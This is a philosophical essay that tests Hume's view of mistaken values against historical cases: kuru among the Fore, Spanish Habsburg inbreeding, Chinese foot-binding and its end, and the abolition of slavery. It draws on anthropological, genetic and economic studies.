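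Robert Glasse, an anthropologist who worked among the Fore in the early 1960s, thought they ate the dead because they liked the meat. *Cultural factors that affected the spatial and temporal epidemiology of kuru* (Whitfield, Pako and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Fore were reluctant to tell early investigators about their religious beliefs. A weakness of this later account is that it relies on interviews from 1996 to 2010 with old people who had seen the rites as children and may have remembered them too fondly. But appetite doesn't explain why the family later gave a feast to compensate the women for eating something unfit for people.

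### A visible disease with a hidden cause

Kuru is a brain disease that destroys balance and coordination. Victims first walk unsteadily, then cannot walk without support, then cannot sit up, and die about a year after the first signs. The cause is a prion, an infectious protein with an abnormal shape. *The epidemiology of kuru* (Alpers, 2008) gives the generally accepted account of its origin. Early in the twentieth century, one person developed a prion disease spontaneously, as about one person in a million does each year worldwide. Relatives ate the body and caught the disease, and their own relatives later ate them. Before that first case, the custom of eating dead relatives carried no such risk, and communities elsewhere practised it without harm.

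Most of the infection was in the brain, which women ate and gave to small children. The children begged for it, although many people thought it would stunt their growth. Boys moved to the men's house at about seven, and from then on they seldom ate human flesh and never the brain. In 1957–59, about 60 per cent of the people who developed kuru were women, 2 per cent were adult men, and nearly all the rest were children and adolescents.

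The deaths were too many to overlook. In the worst-hit villages, kuru deaths from 1957 onwards equalled at least a fifth of the 1958 population. *Understanding kuru* (Lindenbaum, 2008) describes a sample of 125 men over 21 in one community in 1962, of whom 63 had no living wife and 10 had never married. Fathers dug gardens and cooked, which had been women's work, and a groom's family held back the bride price until the bride had lived long enough to bear a child.

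The Fore blamed sorcerers for kuru, as they did for nearly every death. Their theory fitted much of what they saw. They said that villages had bought the secret of kuru sorcery from one another, starting with Uwami in the north, and this matched the epidemic's actual route. From November 1962 to March 1963 they held public meetings to denounce the sorcerers and debate whether kuru might be a sickness instead. Some leaders proposed asking the colonial officer to move all the men to a remote place, to see whether kuru would stop. They never did it, but it would have been a fair test of the theory that the men were killing the women.

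Outsiders also misidentified the cause of kuru. Arthur Carey, an Australian patrol officer, reported the disease in 1951 (*Kuru, the First Human Prion Disease*). Anthropologists speculated about psychosomatic causes, and doctors wondered whether it was an inflammation of the brain (Anderson 2008, *Early perceptions of an epidemic*). By 1961 most medical investigators favoured a genetic explanation.

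### How researchers found the cause

The anthropologists Glasse and Lindenbaum went to the Fore in 1961 to collect family trees that were supposed to confirm the genetic theory. They found that many victims were related only by adoption or by a formal exchange of food and gifts. Old people could also remember the first cases in their villages, in the 1920s and 1930s, whereas a purely genetic disease ought to have been much older. Glasse and Lindenbaum also noticed that the people who fell ill were the ones who ate the dead, but there was little interest when they suggested a link.

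In 1959, the veterinary pathologist William Hadlow noticed that the brains of kuru victims resembled those of sheep with scrapie, an infectious disease that takes a long time to appear. Researchers injected chimpanzees with brain tissue from people who had died of kuru and planned to watch them for ten years. The first animals fell ill after about two years, and the team published the result in 1966.

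The ages of the dead were the other clue. In 1964 Alpers compared the deaths of 1957–59 with those of 1961–63 and found that kuru had almost disappeared among the youngest children. Australian officers had banned eating the dead as soon as they took control of the area, and public feasts had ended by the mid-1950s. Children too young to have attended a feast were growing up healthy, even when their mothers had kuru during pregnancy or while breastfeeding. By 1967 the explanation was complete. Alpers predicted that the youngest victims would be older each year, and they were. No one born after 1959 is recorded as having had kuru.

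The officers and missionaries had opposed the custom because it disgusted them. Neither they nor the Fore saw a connection with kuru when the Fore gave the custom up. Mathews (2008), in *The changing face of kuru*, points out that most transmission had stopped by the time research began in 1957, so the research had almost no part in ending the epidemic. The change that followed the end of the practice helped researchers find out that it was deadly.

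Even so, the evidence was easy to misread. About a thousand people died of kuru between 1957 and 1961, after most families had stopped eating their dead. Anyone who had given up the custom to test whether it caused the disease would have seen women keep dying for years, and might well have concluded that the custom was harmless.

*Kuru in the 21st century* (2006) reports 11 patients whom researchers identified between 1996 and 2004, all born before the feasts ended. *A clinical study of kuru patients with long incubation periods* (Collinge, Whitfield and colleagues, 2008) explains how researchers estimated the incubation periods. Transmission had ended by 1960, so the shortest possible incubation period is the time from 1960 to a patient's first symptoms, which was between 34 and 41 years. For the men, the researchers could count from the age of seven, when boys stopped eating with their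 mothers. This gave 39 to 56 years, though the true figure could be up to seven years longer.

Most incubation periods were much shorter. Alpers puts the average at about 12 years and thinks some were as short as two years. Long incubation periods probably look rarer than they were, because many people who would have developed kuru in old age died of something else first. The last recorded victim died in 2009.

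Researchers traced kuru to the funerals around half a century after the first case. Counting from when the Fore adopted the custom would make little sense, because there was no such harm to detect until the prion appeared.

### What the Fore got wrong

The Fore valued the dead person's safe passage and the family's comfort and protection, and eating the body was one way to secure them. Whitfield, Pako and Alpers (2024), in *Robert Hertz, Anthropophagic Practices and Traditional South Fore Mortuary Rites*, found that the Fore believed burying the body, or placing it in a basket or on a platform, achieved the same ends, and that the dying person often chose the method. A family could therefore honour its dead just as sincerely by burying them.

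The Fore's neighbours provide the best evidence that a false belief was to blame. The Keiagana, the Kanite and several other groups also ate their dead, at first including those who died of kuru. The epidemic faded among them after they concluded that kuru was contagious and stopped eating its victims. The Fore refused to eat people who had died of dysentery or leprosy, which suggests that they would also have refused to eat kuru victims if they had thought the disease could spread this way. The practice fails the standard of what people would want if they were fully informed, though the respect for the dead behind it still meets that standard.

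This separation is slightly too neat. Mourners said that after eating they felt the dead person was part of them, and their grief eased. A few older women may have dug up bodies and eaten from them after the ban, because they thought proper respect required it. For them eating may have become valuable in itself, as money did for Brentano's miser. But they did not know that eating the dead could kill them, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would have chosen if they had known.

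### How the Spanish Habsburgs married

The Habsburgs acquired Spain through the marriage of Philip I to Joanna, the daughter of Ferdinand and Isabella. They knew how easily a wedding could move a kingdom from one family to another, and they increasingly married each other to keep their inheritance. Alvarez, Ceballos and Quinteiro (2009) examined the 11 marriages of the Spanish Habsburg kings in *The Role of Inbreeding in the Extinction of a European Royal Dynasty*. In nine of the marriages the couple were third cousins or closer, and two kings married their nieces.

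A person has two copies of most genes, one from each parent. The inbreeding coefficient, *F*, is the probability that both copies of a given gene come from the same copy in an ancestor the parents share. This matters because many harmful versions of genes cause harm only if a person inherits two of them.

If a brother and sister have a child, *F* is 0.25. The siblings' parents have four copies of the gene between them. For any one of those copies to reach the child through both the brother and the sister, it has to pass from parent to child four times, with a chance of 1/2 each time. The chance is therefore 1/16 for each copy and 4/16 for all four. Each extra generation between the couple and the shared ancestors halves the result, so *F* is 0.125 for the child of an uncle and niece and 0.0625 for the child of first cousins.

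These figures assume that the couple have no other ancestors in common. Alvarez and colleagues built a family tree of more than 3,000 people over 16 generations and found that the kings' parents shared many others. They calculated an *F* of 0.025 for Philip I. In the table, the third column gives the *F* expected from the parents' closest tie alone, and the last column gives the *F* calculated from the whole tree.

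| King | His parents | *F* from that tie alone | *F* from the whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles I | Third cousins | 0.004 | 0.037 |
| Philip II | First cousins | 0.063 | 0.123 |
| Philip III | Uncle and niece | 0.125 | 0.218 |
| Philip IV | First cousins once removed | 0.031 | 0.115 |
| Charles II | Uncle and niece | 0.125 | 0.254 |

By this measure Charles II was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister. *QuickPed*, which describes a program for analysing family trees, lists his parents as uncle and niece but also, among other ties, as first cousins once removed, second cousins once removed and third cousins three times over. A king who considered only that his bride was his niece would have missed about half the inbreeding in their children.

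Between 1527 and 1661, the royal families had 34 children. Ten died before their first birthday and 17 before their tenth. In Spanish villages of the time, where families were far poorer, about 20 per cent of infants died in their first year.

Charles II could not speak until he was four or walk until he was eight. He married twice but had no children, and when he died in 1700 at the age of 38, the French Bourbons took the throne. Spaniards called him *El Hechizado*, the Hexed, so people at the Spanish court also blamed sorcery.

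### How strong the evidence is against the marriages

Alvarez and colleagues compared inbreeding with child survival in eight royal families, including Ferdinand and Isabella's. They estimated that inbreeding at the level of first cousins reduced survival to age ten by 17.8 per cent, plus or minus 12.3. The best modern estimate for the children of first cousins is 4.4 per cent, plus or minus 4.6, though the two figures are not directly comparable.

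The sample is small, with eight families and 51 pregnancies. The estimate of 17.8 per cent excludes miscarriages, stillbirths and deaths in the first month. When the researchers included them, the effect was significant under one of their two statistical methods and just short of significance under the other. Philip IV's two families hardly fit the pattern of lower survival among more inbred children. He had two children who reached the age of ten from seven pregnancies with Elizabeth of Bourbon, a distant cousin, and two from six with his niece Mariana, whose children were five times as inbred.

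The end of the line is harder still to explain with confidence. The researchers suggest that two rare inherited disorders could account for most of Charles's symptoms, but they worked from historical descriptions and call the idea highly speculative. Luck also played a part. Philip IV had an heir by Elizabeth, Baltasar Charles, whose *F* was only 0.050. If he had not died young, the succession might not have depended on Charles. Marriage between relatives also makes up between 20 and 50 per cent of unions in large parts of Asia and Africa today, and those populations have not died out. Repeated marriage within one small circle of families probably made the failure of the line more likely.

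### A policy that defeated its own aim

The Habsburgs married relatives to keep Spain in the family. If inbreeding left Charles childless, the policy defeated itself, because the marriages helped to lose Spain. Each marriage brought an immediate benefit to the king who arranged it, but the harm fell on the children and grew as later kings married relatives with whom they already shared many ancestors. Historians came to suspect inbreeding, but Alvarez and colleagues were the first to test the idea genetically, three centuries after Charles died.

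This was a mistake about means, because a king who wanted above all to keep Spain in the family could have married an outsider without giving up that goal, although the outsider's relatives might then have claimed the throne. The policy arguably worked fairly well, since the family kept Spain for 184 years.

Sometimes any direct attempt to achieve an aim makes it harder to achieve. Mill came to think this about happiness, but he did not conclude that happiness was worthless. When a value is self-defeating, the people who hold it learn that they must pursue it differently or give up hope of achieving it, but they may still be right to care about it.

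The Habsburgs' aim fails one standard of correctness, the survival of the group that lives by it. The Habsburgs would have accepted this standard, because they wanted the family to survive. A republican who thinks that no family should own a country would call the aim mistaken even if Charles had fathered healthy sons, so the extinction of the line gives him no extra evidence.

### What a case against Hume would need

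Hume accepted that people make mistakes when they believe something false or choose means that will not work. The Fore were wrong about how kuru spread, and the Habsburgs were wrong about how to keep a kingdom. Hume could therefore accept both histories without admitting that anyone's fundamental values were mistaken.

To refute him, a critic would have to find people who valued something for its own sake, knew the relevant facts, including who would suffer and how much, and chose effective means. The critic would then have to show that these people were still wrong. An example of such a person would be a Fore mother who fully understood prions but fed her son his grandmother's brain anyway, because she ranked the rite above his life. There is no record of anyone like her, and the neighbours' decision to stop eating kuru victims suggests that few people would have made her choice.

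Even if historians found her, most of the argument would remain to be made. Nearly everyone would condemn her, but Hume could say that they were expressing horror and had not found an error in her reasoning. The critic would have to show that her ranking failed a standard that applied to her whether or not she cared about it. Moral realists believe there is such a standard, and so did Brentano. Historical evidence can rule out ignorance and bad planning as explanations, but no record of what happened to her son could establish that standard.

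### Why a small harm is hard to see

Kuru killed so many people that its victims' families knew something was wrong, but people may not notice when a custom does milder harm. The following calculation illustrates this with numbers that do not come from either case.

Suppose a custom raises the lifetime risk of dying from some illness from 10 to 15 per cent. One village follows the custom, and another village, alike in every other way, does not. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when none exists (5 per cent significance) and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (80 per cent power). A standard approximation gives the number of people they need in each village:

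(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two conventions. The middle bracket measures how much the death counts vary by chance, and the last term is the squared difference in risk.

If each village has 150 people in a generation, about 22 will die of the illness in the village that follows the custom and 15 in the other. Chance can easily hide a gap of that size. In roughly one generation out of ten, the village with the custom will have no more of these deaths than the other. The researchers need five generations to reach 680 people in each village. If the generations are 25 years apart and people live to 70, the fifth will die about 170 years after the birth of the first.

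The size of the harm makes an enormous difference.

| Risk without the custom | Risk with it | People needed in each village | Generations of 150 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | about 60 | 1 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 | 5 |
| 10% | 11% | about 14,700 | 99 |

Real communities would find it hard to trace such harm to a custom. The South Fore lived in groups that averaged 180 people of all ages, and Lindenbaum found that adults knew their family history only two generations back. A custom that children copy faithfully from their parents could continue after everyone has forgotten life without it. If everyone follows the custom, people can't compare themselves with a village that doesn't. Famines, wars and new diseases also change the death rate, and people tend to blame those first.

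The royal family faced the same problem with its own children. If first-cousin marriage raised the share of children who died before age ten from 30 to 34 per cent, an increase close to the modern estimate, researchers would need about 2,100 children in each group to detect the increase. The Habsburgs had 34 children in 134 years. Their later marriages probably did much more harm than that, but even an attentive king would have had trouble telling it from bad luck.

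People can change what they do before they have statistical proof. The Keiagana and the Kanite acted when they only suspected that kuru was contagious. They stood to lose relatively little if they were wrong, because they had other respectable ways to treat a dead body. A Habsburg king who acted on a similar suspicion about marrying his niece would have had to risk letting another family into the succession.

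## Foot-binding in China

Unlike the Fore, who did not know that their funerals could kill them, Chinese mothers who bound their daughters' feet knew that it hurt, because most of them had bound feet too. The custom began about a thousand years ago, and in many places it disappeared within a generation or two in the early twentieth century. Scholars disagree about why it ended. Families may have disliked binding for a long time and then found a way to stop together, or binding may have stopped being profitable.

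### The practice and the values behind it

Historians often trace foot-binding to Yao Niang, a tenth-century palace dancer who wrapped her feet to look daintier. *The Shaping of a Gender Norm* (Fan and Wu, 2023) explains that the practice became popular under the Song dynasty (960–1279). *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, by the political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996), not the error theorist J. L. Mackie, describes how it spread from the palace to the upper classes and then to ordinary families. By 1835, between 50 and 80 per cent of women had bound feet, depending on the place. The main exceptions were poor families who needed women to work in fields or workshops. Binding also grew more severe as it spread, which eventually made dancing a forgotten art.

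A mother usually began binding her daughter's feet when the girl was between five and eight. She bent the four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel, and kept the foot in a tight bandage day and night until it had become a pointed stump about four inches long. The worst pain lasted six to ten years. According to *Distorting Nature*, a medical note from 1883, a family unwinding the bandage after the first month might find ulcers, a large piece of flesh coming away from the sole, and sometimes a missing toe or two. In the late 1890s, *"The Hospital" Nursing Mirror* reported the case of a teacher's daughter, about seven years old, whose feet rotted. Her relatives refused to let doctors amputate, the feet dropped off, and she died after a year and a half. Mackie repeats an estimate that perhaps one girl in ten died from binding, which is hard to check. *Economic correlates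 of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) analyses surveys in which 24.3 per cent of women with bound feet remembered an infection, a figure that excludes girls who died of one.

Families most often gave marriage as their reason for binding a daughter's feet. In a ballad from Henan, a girl with tiny feet marries a scholar and eats meat with her bread, while a girl with large feet marries a blind man and eats bran. People also considered small feet beautiful, and men found them erotic. A woman who could hardly walk was expected to stay at home and stay faithful. Some scholars think that binding also taught girls to endure the demands of married life.

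Foot-binding rested partly on false beliefs, such as the belief that it improved a woman's health and fertility. But correcting those beliefs would not have removed the main reason for it. Most mothers valued binding as a means to a daughter's secure future, which they valued for its own sake. The families who demanded brides with bound feet valued female chastity and seclusion, and they were right that a crippled woman finds it harder to leave the house. Critics can say that binding made women's lives go badly, or that it clashed with the Confucian rule against mutilating the body. Mackie thinks the two were consistent, because people justified both as good for fertility.

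### The harm in old age

Hardly anyone studied the long-term effects of foot-binding until the practice had nearly vanished. Steven Cummings, an American epidemiologist, went to Beijing in 1991 to find out why older Chinese women broke their hips much less often than American women. According to UCSF's *The Neglected Consequences of Foot-Binding* (2020), his second participant arrived with two canes and an oddly wrapped foot. In his two or three months in China, he had never seen anyone like her. When more such women came, he realised that they rarely went out and had come to his laboratory only because his team provided transport.

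Cummings, Ling and Stone (1997), in *Consequences of foot binding among older women in Beijing, China*, reported that 38 per cent of women aged 80 or over had bound feet, as did 18 per cent of those in their seventies. Women with bound feet were less able to squat, did 14.3 per cent worse on a balance test, and had 5.1 per cent lower hip bone density. The sample was 193 randomly selected women, according to the university's news release, reprinted on the web page *Chinese Girl with Bound Feet*. Among those aged 80 or over, 38 per cent of the women with bound feet had fallen in the past year, against 19 per cent of the others, and 43 per cent could not get up from a chair without help, against 26 per cent.

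These groups are small, so chance could explain part of the gap in falls. About 35 of the 93 oldest women had bound feet, and roughly 13 of them had fallen, compared with roughly 11 of the other 58. On the other hand, the sample leaves out women who died before 70, including any whom binding had killed.

The women with bound feet did not report more trouble than other women with cooking, walking or climbing steps. Cummings thought they might have adjusted to their condition or might not like to complain. If their preferences had adapted to what they could still do, their answers would understate what they had lost. Other women with bound feet did manage well. The photographer Jo Farrell found some who had worked in the fields and some who went bowling.

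*The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine* rejected the study because foot-binding was no longer a current medical problem. By the time it was published, about 75 years had passed since mothers bound the feet of the women who were now in their eighties. The falls and thin bones took that long to detect, but the girls felt the pain immediately. They were too young to have a say, and by the time they had one, they were deciding whether to bind their own daughters' feet.

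### Why no family could stop alone

Gerry Mackie argues that families bound their daughters' feet because other families did. He thinks binding began as a way for emperors and other rich men to keep their many wives and concubines from escaping or meeting lovers. Families who hoped to place a daughter in a wealthy household copied it, and families of lower rank copied them in turn. This account of the origin is partly conjecture, but his explanation of why the custom lasted does not depend on it. Once binding was normal, parents believed that no respectable man would marry a girl with natural feet, and men believed that such a girl would make an unfaithful wife.

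Suppose that the Wangs and the Lis each have a son and a daughter, and that the children can marry only into the other family. Each family lets its son marry only a girl raised according to its own custom. The marriages are worth 10 to each family, and the pain and lost health from binding a daughter's feet reduce her family's result by 4. These numbers are invented, and the table lists the Wangs' result first.

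| | The Lis bind | The Lis do not bind |
|---|---|---|
| **The Wangs bind** | 6, 6 | −4, 0 |
| **The Wangs do not bind** | 0, −4 | 10, 10 |

If both families bind, each gets 10 − 4, or 6. If only the Wangs bind, nobody marries, so the Wangs get −4 and the Lis get 0. If neither family binds, each gets 10.

An outcome is an equilibrium if no family can do better by changing its choice alone. When both families bind, if one stops, it drops from 6 to 0, so binding is an equilibrium. When neither binds, if one starts, it drops from 10 to −4, so not binding is also an equilibrium. Both families prefer the second equilibrium, but they can only move to it from the first if both stop binding.

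Several hundred families in a district could not agree to stop binding as easily as two families could, and they might not even have known that they wanted the same thing. A mother who thought binding was cruel but did it anyway looked just like one who approved of it, so each doubter had reason to think she was nearly alone. The missionary Justus Doolittle described such doubters in 1865, reporting that some Chinese thought binding useless but felt obliged to conform so that their daughters could marry properly.

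Mackie found clearer numbers for infibulation, a practice in parts of north-east Africa in which women cut away much of a girl's outer genitals and close the wound. In a 1980 survey of Somali university students, 60 per cent of the women thought genital cutting should end, but 66 per cent planned to have it done to their own daughters. The survey covered only 70 women, all far better educated than most, but it shows how a custom can outlast majority support.

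The convention account also explains why bans failed. China's Manchu rulers prohibited foot-binding in 1665, with severe penalties, and tried again in 1847. But a father who expected his neighbours to ignore the law had reason to ignore it too, because a daughter with unbound feet would have struggled to find a husband.

### How pledges could change a community

In 1874, missionaries in China founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The missionaries took the idea from American campaigners against alcohol, who asked people to sign a pledge to stop drinking. The promise about sons was essential because it gave the unbound daughters someone to marry.

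In a hypothetical district of 1,000 families, 100 that pledge to stop binding may be better off than before if their children have enough possible partners within the group. The other families still do best by binding until, say, 400 have stopped. Members want to recruit more families because each one adds possible husbands and wives. They can also lower the threshold of 400 by persuading outsiders that binding is worse than they thought. If the threshold falls below the number who have already pledged, the remaining families can be expected to stop quickly, even without pledging.

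The reformers publicised the harm and told people that the rest of the world did not bind women's feet. Mackie thinks that people stuck in a bad convention can forget that an alternative exists. That seems doubtful in southern China, where the Hakka, another Han Chinese group, generally did not bind their daughters' feet. A Chinese society against foot-binding, founded in 1897, eventually had 300,000 members. The new republic banned the practice in 1912, and this time the ban worked in many places.

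The best-known figures on how fast foot-binding ended come from Tinghsien (also spelled Dingxian), a conservative rural area south of Beijing that the sociologist Sidney Gamble studied. Mackie reports that the share of women with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These are almost certainly years of birth, because many women whose arches were already broken in 1899 would still have been alive in 1919. EncycloSearch's description of a 1929 survey of more than 500 Tinghsien families, which grouped the women by age, supports this reading. If mothers began binding when a girl was about six, Tinghsien gave up the practice between roughly 1905 and 1925.

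The convention account predicts such a sudden end, and some evidence from outside China also supports it. Mackie later learned that villagers in Senegal who had not heard of his theory had invented the same kind of pledge against genital cutting. The pledge had worked in the village of Malicounda and was spreading.

### Binding as a way to keep girls at work

In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), the anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argue that binding made even very young girls sit still and work with their hands, spinning cotton, weaving, or making mats and shoes. They interviewed 1,800 elderly women, many with bound feet, about the work they had done as girls. On their account, binding ended when factories made thread and cloth so cheaply that a girl's handwork was no longer worth much, and they think industry ended the practice even in Tinghsien.

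Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips tested this explanation on surveys of 4,973 women in Sichuan and 2,710 women in 11 other inland provinces. In Sichuan, girls who made goods for sale or exchange were 1.05 times as likely as other girls to have had their feet bound. In the other provinces, they were 1.24 times as likely. Having heard of a ban as a girl made no difference. They suggest that binding ended district by district, as railways and better roads brought in factory goods. In some markets, raw cotton came to sell for more than homespun thread.

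The evidence is weaker than the book's argument might suggest. The link with commercial handwork held up firmly in Sichuan when the researchers repeatedly resampled their data, but it just missed statistical significance in the other survey. The researchers attribute this to regional differences in the kinds of handwork that mattered. Girls with bound feet spun about as much cotton per day as other girls, though they might have spun more if binding had kept them at the wheel. This finding also counts against the old assumption that binding made daughters an economic burden.

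The surveys also seem to show that binding did little to improve a girl's marriage prospects. In Sichuan, 34 per cent of the women whose feet had ever been bound married into a better-off family, against 30 per cent of the rest. But most of the women in these surveys were born after 1905, when the custom was already collapsing. Mackie's theory predicts that natural feet stop being a handicap once enough families stop binding, so these marriages are weak evidence of how binding affected a girl's prospects in 1850.

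Gates told Mackie that hardly any of the women she surveyed remembered hearing propaganda against binding. He replied that villagers could have copied the elite without meeting a campaigner. That explanation is possible, but it makes his account harder to test in the countryside, where most people lived.

### Tests in Taiwan and in the imperial examinations

Japan took over Taiwan in 1895 and campaigned against foot-binding there without at first banning it. Cheng, Fan and Wu (2021), in *Sweet Unbinding*, used census records to track the practice among the Hoklo, the island's largest ethnic group. In 1905, 75 to 80 per cent of the women who had grown up before the campaign had bound feet, compared with 54.6 per cent of girls aged 11 to 15. Some parents had evidently stopped binding their daughters' feet, though fewer than 1 per cent of the women who already had bound feet had taken off the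 bandages.

A sugar boom then increased the demand for women's work, since an area of sugar cane required about five times as many days of it as the same area of rice. By 1915, 63.1 per cent of the women whose feet had ever been bound had unbound them, even though this was painful and restored only part of their strength. Unbinding was more common where farmers had planted more cane. Cheng and colleagues checked whether cane was the cause by comparing townships using the routes of railways that carried only cane, and the effect remained.

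They also found support for the marriage explanation. Hakka men did not look for brides with bound feet, and the Hakka and Hoklo often intermarried. Where the Hakka made up more than about 6 per cent of a village or district, far fewer Hoklo women had bound feet. The sharp drop resembles the tipping point in Mackie's model, but it is a correlation, and these places may have differed in other ways.

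Fan and Wu looked for the custom's origins. Under the Song dynasty, examinations became the main route into government, so a clever man from an ordinary family could rise. A woman could rise only by marrying such a man, so parents had a reason to compete for him. Fan and Wu measured this competition by the quota of successful candidates the government set for each county. A one-standard-deviation increase in the quota raised the prevalence of binding by 17 percentage points. A similar increase in the land's suitability for rice, which required more field labour from women than wheat did, lowered it by 5.7 points. Cheng and colleagues criticised the data in Fan and Wu's earlier work as a small set of loosely worded recollections, so these figures are probably less precise than they look. Still, marriage and work probably both mattered, in proportions that varied from place to place.

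### Correcting a value or losing the use for it

If Mackie is right, Chinese families recognised the harm of foot-binding long before they stopped, but took centuries to find a way to act on what they knew. A society can then live by a terrible value that few of its members hold, and parents who bind their daughters' feet may be wrong only about what their neighbours privately think. The labour account does not require anyone to have corrected even that mistake. A mother in 1890 and her daughter in 1925 could have had the same concern for a girl's pain and for the family's income, but acted differently because the price of thread had fallen.

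When people give up a value that still benefits them, it suggests that they came to see it as mistaken, not that it had stopped being useful. Taiwanese parents who stopped binding their daughters' feet before the sugar boom are a fairly good example, though some may have wanted to please their new rulers. Most of the women who unbound their feet during the boom are a poor example because they had a new reason to want strong feet.

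Another sign of whether people have changed their minds about a practice is whether they resume it once the pressure to stop ends. In inland China, many women took off their bandages to avoid a fine or to flee the Japanese army, then bound their feet again once the danger had passed. They had not changed their minds about binding. Its permanent disappearance is better evidence that people did, but factory thread never became expensive again, so nobody knows whether families would have resumed binding if it had.

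People who have recognised a mistake can usually say what it was, but many of the elderly women in the surveys still believed that binding had helped girls to marry well. People who had come to see binding as an injustice would probably also have questioned related customs. Yet binding was ending in the cities in 1900, and a survey of Chinese city dwellers found that parents had arranged 54 per cent of the marriages that took place between 1900 and 1938. The idea that a family may decide a daughter's life for her seems to have outlasted binding.

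Both explanations can be true of the same mother. She may have always hated binding but continued while it earned money or helped her daughter marry, then stopped with relief when it no longer did. In that case, her concern for her daughter had been outweighed rather than mistaken, and the fall in the price of thread let her act on it. Condemning foot-binding is easy now that nobody gains from it. There would be clearer evidence that people had corrected a mistaken value if they gave up a practice that was still making them rich, as the movements against slavery demanded.

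## Slavery and its abolition

When the British Parliament voted in 1833 to end slavery in the Caribbean, plantation owners were still living off the sugar that enslaved people grew. Railton's traveller stopped drinking milk because it made him feel ill, but a planter felt no pain when his overseer whipped someone, and he kept the profit from the work. Slavery is therefore the hardest case for the idea that people discover a value is mistaken by suffering its effects.

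Slaveholding was long considered respectable. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, quotes Aristotle's remark that the art of justly acquiring slaves is a kind of hunting or war. He also quotes a biblical law under which a master is not punished for beating a slave if the slave gets up after a day or two.

### Who noticed

Enslaved people noticed at once that slavery was wrong. They ran away, broke tools, walked off plantations without a pass, and killed and roasted their owners' pigs. In the Prindle Institute podcast episode *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson, a philosopher, calls every such act a declaration that the person did not accept the system. On Christmas Day 1831, tens of thousands of people in Jamaica stopped work, led by Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon. Two days later, fires broke out across the parish of Saint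 James. The planters' militia put down the uprising after about a week, and the authorities executed several hundred people.

In 1780 an enslaved woman called Bett, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a public reading of the Massachusetts constitution, which declared that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom on that ground and won, as Cofnas (2019) recounts in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*. In London, the former slaves Ottobah Cugoano and Olaudah Equiano published books against slavery.

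The wrong of slavery went unnoticed, or at least officially unacknowledged, only among people with the power to end it. The first Africans whom traders shipped to the Americas, in the early sixteenth century, knew immediately that they were being harmed, but Parliament did not outlaw the British slave trade until 1807, about three hundred years later.

Resistance shows that people hated being slaves, but it does not show that slavery is wrong. Prisoners also try to escape, and in ancient Rome freed slaves often bought slaves of their own. But resistance is good evidence against the claim, often made by American slaveholders, that their slaves were happier than northern wage workers, whom an employer could dismiss in a recession. Anderson answers that slaves kept escaping to the north, while free workers did not go south in any numbers asking to be enslaved.

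People who profited from slavery also tried to control what others saw of it. They responded to abolitionists' pictures of the horrors of the slave trade with pictures of a peaceful, harmonious Caribbean, according to *Hidden In Plain Sight*, an account of people who escaped slavery in Jamaica.

The beliefs that slaves were happy and that Africans could not manage freedom are beliefs about facts. If slaveholders sincerely held them, Hume could attribute much of the slaveholders' error to them. Without these beliefs, only a ranking remains, in which one person's wealth and status count for more than another person's liberty. British defenders of the trade were fairly open about this ranking. Tam reports in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* that they avoided questions of justice and argued from the national economy. A critic of Hume needs an example of someone who had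 the facts and was still wrong. A member of Parliament who knew what happened on slave ships and still preferred the revenue comes closer to this than any Fore mourner or Habsburg king.

Critics have argued that slavery failed several standards because it denied people the respect they are owed, made their lives go badly, and contradicted what Christians and republicans said they believed. It did not obviously fail the standard of survival, since slave societies lasted for centuries.

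### Whether slaveholders could have known better

In 1994 the American philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argued that what looks like a past culture's moral blindness is often affected ignorance, which means choosing not to know what one can and should know. An investor in slave ships affects ignorance if he reads the accounts every year but avoids asking how the captives died. Moody-Adams rejected the idea that a culture can make its members unable to see that a practice is wrong.

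Some philosophers think moral ignorance can excuse people who took part in slavery. Michael Slote suggested in 1982 that the ancient Greeks could not have seen what was wrong with it. Gideon Rosen (2003) imagined a lord among the Hittites, an ancient people of what is now Turkey, who buys and sells people in a society where nobody questions the practice. Rosen agrees that the lord does wrong, but thinks it would have taken a moral genius to see it and that we should not blame the lord for failing to be one.

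The two sides often have different slaveholders in mind. A Virginia planter in 1850 had heard the case against slavery many times. He also lived under laws against teaching slaves to read, which would have been pointless if slaves were as contented as he said. The Hittite lord had heard no such case, but he could have asked his slaves whether they wanted to be free. Masters in many ancient societies offered freedom as a reward for good service, so they knew that slaves wanted it. But a master could know this without seeing that he had no right to withhold freedom, and the lord may have had no help in seeing that.

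John Newton, an English slave-ship captain, is a harder case. He was deeply religious but had no scruples about the trade, and he came to look back on it with horror only later in life, after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* summarises a lecture in which Anderson uses Newton's story to show how a movement can awaken a person's conscience. Tam points out that Newton may have changed his mind before the movement began, although historians disagree about this. Newton published his account of the cruelty on the ships in 1788. If he had known for years by then that the trade was wrong, his case shows how long a person can stay silent when the people around him do too.

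### How power distorts moral judgment

Anderson thinks that affected ignorance is part of a wider problem. People who can enforce what they want without answering to those who suffer for it find it very hard to tell what they want from what is right. They often distort the facts or the principle, without realising it, until the principle no longer requires much of them.

Her main example is the French philosopher Condorcet, who opposed slavery. He held that all human beings have rights and that slavery violates them. But he imagined that slaves freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that the colonies would collapse. He therefore proposed freeing them over several decades, while their masters taught them to use freedom responsibly. Yet he had described these same masters as rapists, robbers and murderers. When he argued for women's rights, he wanted women to have them immediately.

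Condorcet could have defended the difference by saying that nobody expected violence from Frenchwomen. His choice of teachers is harder to defend. Anderson concludes that his privilege and isolation from slaves led him to misjudge what they would do.

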